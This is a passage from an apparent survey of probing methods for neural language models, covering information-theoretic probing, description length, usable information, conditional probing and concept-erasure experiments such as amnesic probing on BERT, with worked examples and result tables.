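where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones $p$, and is never negative. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task.

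### Testing the premises

The second step holds because the data-processing inequality is a theorem, but the argument also assumes that the vectors are unique. Pimentel and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that there are uncountably many real vectors but only countably many sentences, so a repeated vector is extremely unlikely. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but this hardly matters, since 768 numbers of 32 bits each can form $2^{24{,}576}$ different vectors.

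However, the counting argument doesn't cover encoders that systematically ignore part of the sentence. A left-to-right encoder can't distinguish the "with" in "a book with her savings" from the "with" in "a book with a torn cover", so its vector for the word has less information about the supertag than the sentence does. The assumption is plausible for encoders that use context on both sides of a word, such as BERT.

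Mutual information is also harder to estimate than the theory suggests. Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages, for parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared it with one-hot vectors and fastText, static vectors that also use parts of a word's spelling. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the entropy of the tags and the uncertainty left by each representation, in bits, for five of the languages.

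| Language | Entropy of tags | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

Pimentel and colleagues found that fastText left less uncertainty than BERT in six of the eleven languages. In theory this can't happen, because BERT's vector identifies the word and fastText uses only the word's identity. They explain that a finite training set makes some of the necessary functions hard to learn. Even their strongest probes therefore partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

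They describe BERT's advantage as small because the 0.16 bits it gains over fastText in English are only 4.4% of the tags' entropy. But those 0.16 bits are 41% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. For English dependency labels, BERT leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty and fastText leaves 1.00, so BERT's gain is 12% of the labels' entropy and 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves.

The first step of the argument is the most doubtful. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that assigning each sentence its own arbitrary number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, but the numbers would be much less useful. They accept the proof and conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues partly agree, since they end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

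### An autoencoder that copies sentences

Belinkov and colleagues had already found an encoder that preserved sentences almost perfectly but was poor for tagging. Along with their translation systems, they trained an autoencoder, which used the same kind of network to reproduce its English input sentence. It scored 96.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference text.

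| Source of predictions | Parts of speech | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, layer 4 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| Translation encoders, layer 4 | 90.5 to 92.5 | 87.7 to 88.6 |
| Most frequent tag | 91.95 | 82.00 |

The autoencoder scores lower than every translation encoder on both tasks. This is also true in a smaller experiment with 200,000 training sentences, where it scores 85.2 on parts of speech and 80.7 on semantic tags. In the main experiment, its top layer scores slightly lower on parts of speech than its layer 0, which scores 87.4. Evidently, an encoder can preserve a sentence without making its grammar easy to extract.

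This comparison doesn't fully separate information from ease of extraction, because the autoencoder's decoder can use the vectors of all the words, whereas the probe receives only one. To copy a sentence, the autoencoder mainly needs each vector to identify its own word, so individual vectors may lack some context. But a probe that could identify the word would need no context to match the most-frequent-tag baseline, and this one falls five points short on parts of speech. That part of the gap is probably because the probe has difficulty identifying words from their vectors.

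### Control functions and control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as an alternative to control tasks. A control task changes the labels, while a control function $c$ simplifies the representation, for example by reducing it to the identity of the word. They then measure the gain,

$$I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

In the example with "Sarah" and "book", the contextual vector provides 0.5 bits more information than word identity. The comparisons of BERT with fastText and one-hot vectors estimate such gains. With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's tag, which is again a fact about the language.

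They also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two kinds of control nearly coincide. They also defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction, since a probe's loss can be low either because the vectors are informative or because the probe fits the task well. If researchers measure both controls by loss, each one estimates $I(T;R)$ with an error of

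$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_c),$$

apart from constants, where the subscript $c$ marks the control experiment. Nobody can compute these terms, but they cancel if the probe fits the real and control data about equally well.

The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. This assumption is false for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the label depends on the word and a large MLP predicted 92.8% of the labels correctly. The conclusion still holds for choosing between probes on the same vectors, because the missing term is the same for every probe.

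The experimental evidence that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlations between the two were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this strong agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based rankings within one kind of control have similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are close to zero, so the two criteria would often select different probes. Belinkov describes the controls as almost equivalent in theory and practice, but these results support only the theoretical claim.

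### Description length

One way to define ease of extraction is to count both the effort needed to learn the labels and the errors that remain. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. The description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident, correct probe therefore makes the message short, but Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to give him one.

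The online code does this without sending the probe itself. Alice sends a first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ kinds of label and blocks $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_S$, the first of which has $n_1$ labels, the total is

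$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{(r,t) \in \mathcal{D}_j} -\log_2 q_{j-1}(t \mid r),$$

where $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$.

The Penn Treebank has 45 tags, so sending a tag without a probe takes $\log_2 45 = 5.49$ bits. Suppose Alice sends 8,000 tags in four blocks, and she needs the following numbers of bits per tag with probes on two encoders.

| Block | Tags | Bits per tag, encoder A | Bits per tag, encoder B |
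|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.49 | 5.49 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total is $5{,}490 + 500 + 600 + 800 = 7{,}390$ bits for encoder A and $5{,}490 + 2{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 800 = 10{,}290$ bits for encoder B. The final probes are equally good, but B's code is 39% longer because its probe needed more examples.

The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message. Its length is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels plus a penalty for specifying the weights precisely, so a simple probe takes fewer bits to send. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists these two codes as the standard ways to compute description length for neural networks.

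Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the training set's 950,028 tags without a probe would take about 5,217 kilobits. The table gives the length of the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
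| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, encoding the real tags takes 96 kilobits, or about 0.1 bits per tag. The first block, 0.1% of the data, accounts for 5.2 of those kilobits. On layer 0, the probe predicts random labels more accurately than real tags, but the random labels take 75% more bits to encode because the probe has to learn them word by word.

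The variational code gives similar results, with 85 kilobits for the real tags on layer 1 and 470 for the random ones. It also removes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrink from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

These results help with the disagreement over ELMo's layers. Selectivity is higher on layer 2, but the real tags take fewer bits to encode on layer 1. Accuracy distinguishes the two layers poorly, since their ranking changed when Voita and Titov trained the probes from different random starting points, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

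Description length also distinguishes trained encoders from untrained ones. On another corpus, part-of-speech probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's layer 1 and 95.7% when random matrices replaced the weights above layer 0. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained version and 294 kilobits, or 53% longer, for the random one.

Voita and Titov report that context helps the random encoder less than half as much as the trained one, which is true if the gain is measured as the increase in compression ratio. Measured in kilobits, however, the trained encoder saves 270 from layer 0's 462, and the random one saves 168, or 62% as much. Much of the saving from context therefore occurs without training the contextual layers.

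The measure depends on the experimenter's choices. The variational code needs a prior distribution over the probe's weights, and Pimentel and colleagues warn in their work on Pareto probing that researchers could choose a prior to favour particular probes. The online code avoids this choice, but its length depends on the probe's architecture and training. Voita and Titov's main comparisons held up across ten probes of different sizes, all of them MLPs.

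### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They restrict the observer to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

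$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](t)\big].$$

The usable information is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without access to $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a vector has two numbers, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is whether their signs match. The mutual information between the vector and the label is one bit, because the numbers determine the label. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear probe can read the label from the product, and the usable information rises to one bit.

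Processing can therefore create usable information but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted text already determines the content, but a reader can use that content only after decryption. Similarly, BERT can make a sentence's parts of speech easier to extract without adding information to the sentence. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) relies on the same distinction between total information and what a limited predictor can extract.

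A claim about usable information depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. "This layer has 3 bits of linearly usable information about parts of speech" is more precise than "this layer contains parts of speech" because it specifies the family of predictors. Unlike description length, usable information does not measure how many examples a probe needs, because it is defined by the best predictor in the family. Researchers have to estimate it from limited data, and Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates are more reliable for simpler families.

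### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues extended Xu and colleagues' measure to tagging to find out what a layer adds to the context-free word vector. The usual method trains one probe on the layer and another on the word vector, then subtracts the scores. This can mislead if the layer has lost information that the word vector still provides. For example, a layer that encoded only the unusual tags, such as "book" as a verb, would score badly because most words have their usual tag, even though the layer adds information the word vector lacks.

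Conditional probing gives the word vector $B$ to both probes. One probe receives $B$ joined to the layer's vector $R$, and the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in loss estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R).$$

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to RoBERTa (base), using linear probes for 17 part-of-speech tags. The table gives each layer's gain over layer 0 in bits, calculated from their losses.

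| Layer | Separate probes | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

With separate probes, the gain falls by 20% between layers 4 and 12, but with conditional probing it falls by only 3%. The upper layers mostly lose what the word vector already provides, while the information from context remains usable. This is a more specific explanation for at least some of the decline that earlier studies found in top layers.

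For ELMo, the gains are 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2 with separate probes, and 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing. Layer 1's lead is smaller with conditional probing, so Hewitt and Liang were right to suspect that access to word identity exaggerated it.

The pattern doesn't hold for every property. For dependency labels, conditioning on the word vector reduces but does not remove the decline in RoBERTa's upper layers. For named entities and sentiment, it barely changes the trend.

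A linear probe on the joined vectors can only add up the evidence from each part. If a layer encoded only "this word does not have its usual tag", the probe would need to combine that signal with the word's identity, which it may be unable to do. Conditional probing could then miss useful information, and a different family of probes might give a different result.

### Accuracy against complexity

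Description length combines accuracy and complexity in one number, while the Pareto probing of Pimentel and colleagues measures them separately. An encoder's Pareto curve consists of the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The hypervolume, which is the area under this curve, summarises how accurate the encoder's probes are across the range of complexity.

For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they used accuracy on training data with shuffled labels. They trained 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers for each combination of language, representation and task. The table gives the hypervolumes for English with the shuffled-label measure.

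| Representation | Parts of speech | Dependency parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One-hot | 0.70 | 0.32 |

BERT outperforms fastText by 0.04 on parts of speech and by 0.17 on parsing. The most-frequent-tag baseline gets 86% of these English part-of-speech tags right, which leaves little room for BERT to do better. In Marathi, however, fastText scores slightly higher than BERT on parsing, at 0.27 compared with 0.25.

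The results also change with the measure of complexity. With the nuclear norm, BERT scores higher than fastText on parts of speech in English (0.91 to 0.87), but lower in Finnish (0.86 to 0.90) and Turkish (0.84 to 0.88). The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to choose a cut-off of 400 to compute the hypervolumes. They recommend showing the full curves alongside the hypervolumes.

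### How much data a probe needs

All these measures rely on differences between probes, and these differences may be too small to detect with a given dataset. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies how large a dataset must be to compare two probing set-ups reliably, using sentence-level tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is in the past or present tense.

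For tense, they compared logistic regression on BERT with the same probe on averaged GloVe vectors. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to give a significance test at least an 80% chance of detecting BERT's advantage, but 4,096 test sentences with 16,384 training sentences were enough. Part-of-speech test sets are larger (the Penn Treebank's has over 50,000 tokens), but tokens from the same sentence are not independent, and the differences between good encoders are often tiny.

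Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for predicting the necessary training size from a small pilot study. It calculates how much data is needed to bring a theoretical limit on the gap between a trained probe's accuracy and the best possible accuracy down to half the difference between the two set-ups. For the tense comparison, the formula gave between 158,000 and 4.6 million training sentences, depending on the pilot study, which is about 10 to 280 times the number that proved sufficient.

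The formula also miscounts the possible probes. For a probe with $D+1$ weights of 32 bits each, Zhu and colleagues count $2^{32} \times (D+1)$, but the correct number is $2^{32(D+1)}$. With $D = 768$, correcting this would make the recommendations roughly 350 times larger still. Their experiments are a better guide than the formula and suggest drawing repeated samples of increasing size until the difference between two encoders is stable.

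## Whether the model uses the property

Suppose a network represents each word with two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and the second carries some other fact about the word. The network computes its output as

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2.$$

A linear probe can read the part of speech from $h_1$ with 100% accuracy. Selectivity and description length wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the tag is in the vector and is easy to extract. Yet the network does not use the tag, since an experimenter could set $h_1$ to any value without changing the output.

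In a real network, the weights that matter lie in many layers, with non-linear steps between them, so researchers cannot simply check whether they are zero. Researchers have instead trained a model on a task where a property cannot help and then probed for it anyway, or erased a property from a trained model's representations and measured the change in its output.

### Properties that cannot help

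In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained LSTM and bag-of-words encoders on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. Since tense is the same in every example, it can't help the model choose an answer. They built two similar versions, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

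They then probed the sentence vectors with an MLP. The words that determine the label never appeared in both the training and test data, which rules out memorisation. The table gives probe accuracy for an LSTM encoder that averages its word vectors; chance is 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
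| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Across all the encoders, the largest drop was 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. In another comparison that also used random word vectors, holding tense constant again hardly changed accuracy (63.1% against 63.8%).

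An encoder can pick up information that is irrelevant to its task. Ravichander and colleagues gave an encoder the artificial task of deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. With smaller encoders, probe accuracy fell while task accuracy stayed the same, so an encoder seems to keep irrelevant information when it has spare capacity.

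The controls for tense and number are imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with simple rules, which agreed with the probing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. The rules also applied only to main verbs. Still, if the vectors encoded tense because it was useful for the task, removing most of the variation in tense should have lowered the probe scores noticeably.

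This design doesn't work for BERT, which learns by predicting words. Almost any grammatical property could help with that, and researchers can't hold them all constant in ordinary text, so they have to erase a property to find out whether BERT uses it.

### Three ways to erase a property

Erasure changes representations so that a given class of probe can no longer predict a property from them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which uses probes to find what to remove:

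1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. If the property has two values, the probe has a single weight vector $w$.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = \left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right) h.$$

3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most frequent label.

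After step 2, $w^\top h' = 0$ for every word, so the old probe can no longer predict the property. Other directions may still predict it, so the method has to repeat. With $K$ labels, a probe has $K$ weight vectors, and each round can remove up to $K$ directions.

Mean projection needs no probe. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed removing the directions that separate the labels' average vectors. With several labels, the direction for label $i$ is

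$$w_i = u_i - u_{\text{rest}},$$

where $u_i$ is the average vector of the words with label $i$ and $u_{\text{rest}}$ is the average of all the others. The experimenter projects out all of these directions in one step.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear predictor's average score on a label's words equals its score at their average vector. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, spreading the scores around that average cannot lower the expected loss. So if all the labels share one average vector, a linear predictor can do no better than give every word the same answer.

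Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W \,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ "whitens" the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

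An example with four words shows how the methods differ. The second number in each word's vector is 1 if the word is common and −1 if it is rare. The first number is the second plus 1 for nouns, and the second minus 1 for verbs.

| Word | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Rare noun | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
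| Common verb | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Rare verb | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The linear probe with the widest margin has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Projecting this direction out replaces both numbers with their average. The noun and verb averages still differ, and a new probe can label three of the four words correctly, so INLP runs again and removes the only direction left, erasing word frequency along with the tag.

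The average noun is (1, 0) and the average verb is (−1, 0), so mean projection removes the first number and keeps the second. LEACE subtracts only the 1 that marks a noun or the −1 that marks a verb. Both methods keep the frequency information. The mean squared change is 3 for INLP, 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

### Non-linear traces

All three methods prevent only linear probes from recovering the property. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender associations from GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still reached 85.0%.

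Linear erasure can even leave a property untouched. In the earlier example, where the label depends on whether two numbers have the same sign, the average vector is zero for both labels, so LEACE changes nothing and an MLP probe still works. The later layers of a transformer are also non-linear, so they may be able to use what a linear eraser leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues address this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, so that if a property reappears in linear form at one layer, it is erased before the next.

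### Amnesic Probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT (base) needs to predict words. They erased a property from the final layer's vectors and passed the result to BERT's word-prediction step. The properties they tested were dependency labels, named entities, two sets of part-of-speech tags, and the starts and ends of phrases.

Any large change to the vectors could harm BERT, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for masked words. Before erasure, BERT's accuracy was 56.98% on the data for the first three properties and 57.71% on the data for the others.

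| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.19 | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 78.32 | 675 | 6.01 | 24.69 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 84.40 | 240 | 33.28 | 54.55 |
| Named entities | 90.68 | 95 | 48.39 | 56.88 |
| Phrase starts | 85.53 | 35 | 56.89 | 57.46 |
| Phrase ends | 83.21 | 52 | 56.19 | 57.27 |

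The result for dependency labels is uninformative because INLP removed 820 directions and BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Nothing was left of the vectors in either condition, so the two scores are identical.

Erasing the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags had a much clearer effect. It lowered accuracy by 24 points, while random removal lowered it by about two. Function words were affected most. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Without part-of-speech information, it apparently often failed to detect that the sentence needed a function word.

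Phrase boundaries are the best example of a property that the final layer encodes but barely uses. Probes found them with 83 to 86% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing them lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by at most 1.5 points. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, erasing them slightly improved accuracy. BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier, since erasing them from the middle layers lowered accuracy more.

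Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was about 0.09 in size, with a p-value of 0.87. But with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the result can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

Elazar and colleagues' measure of importance is also doubtful. The more directions INLP removed for a property, the more the removal hurt BERT, and this held across all six properties in both the masked and the visible-word settings. They warn against concluding that one property matters more than another, because the amount of erasure differs.

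They also erased the coarse tags from earlier layers. For masked words, erasing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where BERT uses the information.

When Elazar and colleagues left the input words unmasked and erased the tags from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers probably rebuilt the tags from non-linear traces.

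### The 2025 re-examination

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment with all three erasure methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). They covered dependency labels and both sets of part-of-speech tags, but could not get the original data for named entities and phrase boundaries. The table gives BERT's accuracy on masked words, which was 56.98% before any change.

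| What the experimenters removed | Dependency labels | 45 part-of-speech tags | 12 part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by INLP | 16.96 | 13.94 | 33.29 |
| As many random directions | 9.24 | 4.67 | 54.29 |
| Property, by mean projection | 44.61 | 34.20 | 48.56 |
| As many random directions | 56.70 | 56.69 | 56.87 |
| Property, by LEACE | 48.20 | 37.60 | 50.44 |
| As many random directions | 56.54 | 56.58 | 56.74 |

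With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for dependency labels and for the 45 tags, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argue that INLP can't establish that BERT uses these properties. BERT scored 4.67 for the 45 tags in this experiment and for dependency labels in the original one. In both cases, the experimenters had removed more directions than the vector has dimensions, so 4.67 is probably the score BERT gets when the vector contains nothing.

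However, the INLP comparison was unfair. For the 45 tags, INLP nominally removed 900 directions, but many overlapped, so the vectors lost only 440 of their 760 independent dimensions. Random directions rarely overlap, so removing 900 of them would erase everything. The random control therefore removed much more than the INLP erasure it was supposed to match, which makes the result inconclusive about whether BERT uses the 45 tags.

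Mean projection and LEACE avoid the problem because they remove only one direction per label, for a total of at most 45. Removing that many random directions lowered performance by less than half a point, while erasing the properties lowered it by between 6.5 and 23 points.

The original finding that BERT uses part-of-speech information therefore still holds, but the effect is much smaller. The loss from erasing the 45 tags falls from 51 points in the original experiment to 23 with mean projection and 19 with LEACE. For the 12 tags, it falls from 24 points to 8 and 7. Erasing dependency labels now gives usable evidence, with a loss of 12 points under mean projection and 9 under LEACE. These labels no longer appear to matter most, since erasing the 45 tags causes about twice the loss.

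The result for phrase boundaries probably still holds too, although nobody has retested it. INLP removes too much, which can make an unused property look important. It is much less likely to make an important property look unused, unless it leaves non-linear traces of the property behind. The lack of correlation between probe accuracy and importance is less certain, because it depends on the sizes of the effects, and those have changed.

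To check whether the damage came from losing the property itself, both studies also added the correct labels back to the erased vectors and retrained the output step. In the newer study, this raised accuracy on masked words to between 62 and 67% with every erasure method, above the original 56.98%. Accuracy rose this high because the correct label for a hidden word is a strong clue to the word, so the recovery is poor evidence that erasure removed nothing else.

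### Damage to correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that even when a property has its own feature that predicts it perfectly, a probe tends to rely on other features that correlate with the property. Erasing the probe's direction then damages those features too.

For example, suppose the network from the start of this section, which reads only $h_2$, gives its nouns the vectors (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and its verbs the same vectors with the signs reversed. A probe that uses only $h_1$ classifies every word correctly, and the nearest word is at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies every word correctly, and its nearest words are at distance $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Methods that maximize the margin, such as the classifiers in Amnesic Probing, will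 produce the probe that uses both numbers.

Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), turns the noun (3, 1) into (1, −1). The network's output for this word changes from 1 to −1, although the network never used $h_1$. An experimenter who saw this change would wrongly conclude that the network uses part of speech.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with real classifiers. They trained each one only on examples that shared a single value of a concept, so it had no reason to use that concept, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done with tense. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions, and the concept was whether a sentence contains a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". When they ran INLP on data where negation correlated with contradiction, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance, but this did not happen on data without the correlation.

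Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. On an artificial task, its first rounds mixed the two kinds of feature, which made a classifier that had ignored the concept start to depend on it.

Mean projection and LEACE don't train a probe, but they still face some of the same difficulty. In the two-number example, $h_2$ averages 1/3 for nouns and −1/3 for verbs. A linear probe can use any difference in averages, so perfect linear erasure has to change $h_2$ as well. Similarly, in BERT, a word's part of speech correlates with its meaning, frequency and position. Some of the loss that remains with LEACE may come from changing these correlated features. The random control does not test for this, because random directions are unlikely to align with anything useful. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a newer linear eraser, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the main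 task's labels, which should protect more of what the model needs.

### Grammatical number in BERT

The argument that a model uses a property is stronger when the model's task clearly requires that property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose subject-verb agreement. BERT is given a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies" with the verb masked, and succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". Doing this reliably requires the information that "boy" is singular.

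The experiment used INLP to erase grammatical number from the representation of either the subject noun or the masked verb, one layer at a time. The table shows the resulting drop in agreement accuracy, in percentage points.

| Layer | Number erased from noun | Random directions, noun | Number erased from masked verb | Random directions, masked verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
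| 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |

Erasing the noun's number hurts performance in the lower layers, while erasing the verb's number hurts it in the top four. BERT evidently copies the information from the noun to the verb's position in the layers between. After that, changing the noun no longer affects performance.

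The upper layers also encode the noun's number without using it for agreement. A linear probe can read the number almost perfectly at every layer, but erasing it from layers 9 to 12 has no effect on agreement. The same property can therefore be essential to a task at one layer and irrelevant to it a few layers later.

Lasri and colleagues removed between 13 and 70 directions at nearly every layer, so INLP may again have removed more than number. This is less worrying because removing verbs' number directions from nouns, or nouns' number directions from verbs, did little harm. BERT thus encodes number differently in nouns and verbs, and the damage depends on removing the directions that encode number in that kind of word.

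They also prevented the masked verb in BERT from attending directly to the subject across a range of layers, which lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points. Most of the information about the subject's number therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

### Grammatical number in left-to-right models

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found similar evidence in three decoders, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. This let them change one feature at a time instead of erasing all linear information about number.

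They took pairs such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", and replaced a feature's value on "men" with its value on "man". Let $B$ measure how strongly the model prefers singular to plural verbs as the next word. The feature's effect is

$$\frac{B_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}},$$

so 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the plural sentence as if it were singular. For sentences of this kind, the strongest single feature scored 0.56 in Gemma and 0.46 in Llama. Changing the singular sentence in the opposite direction scored 0.26 and 0.69.

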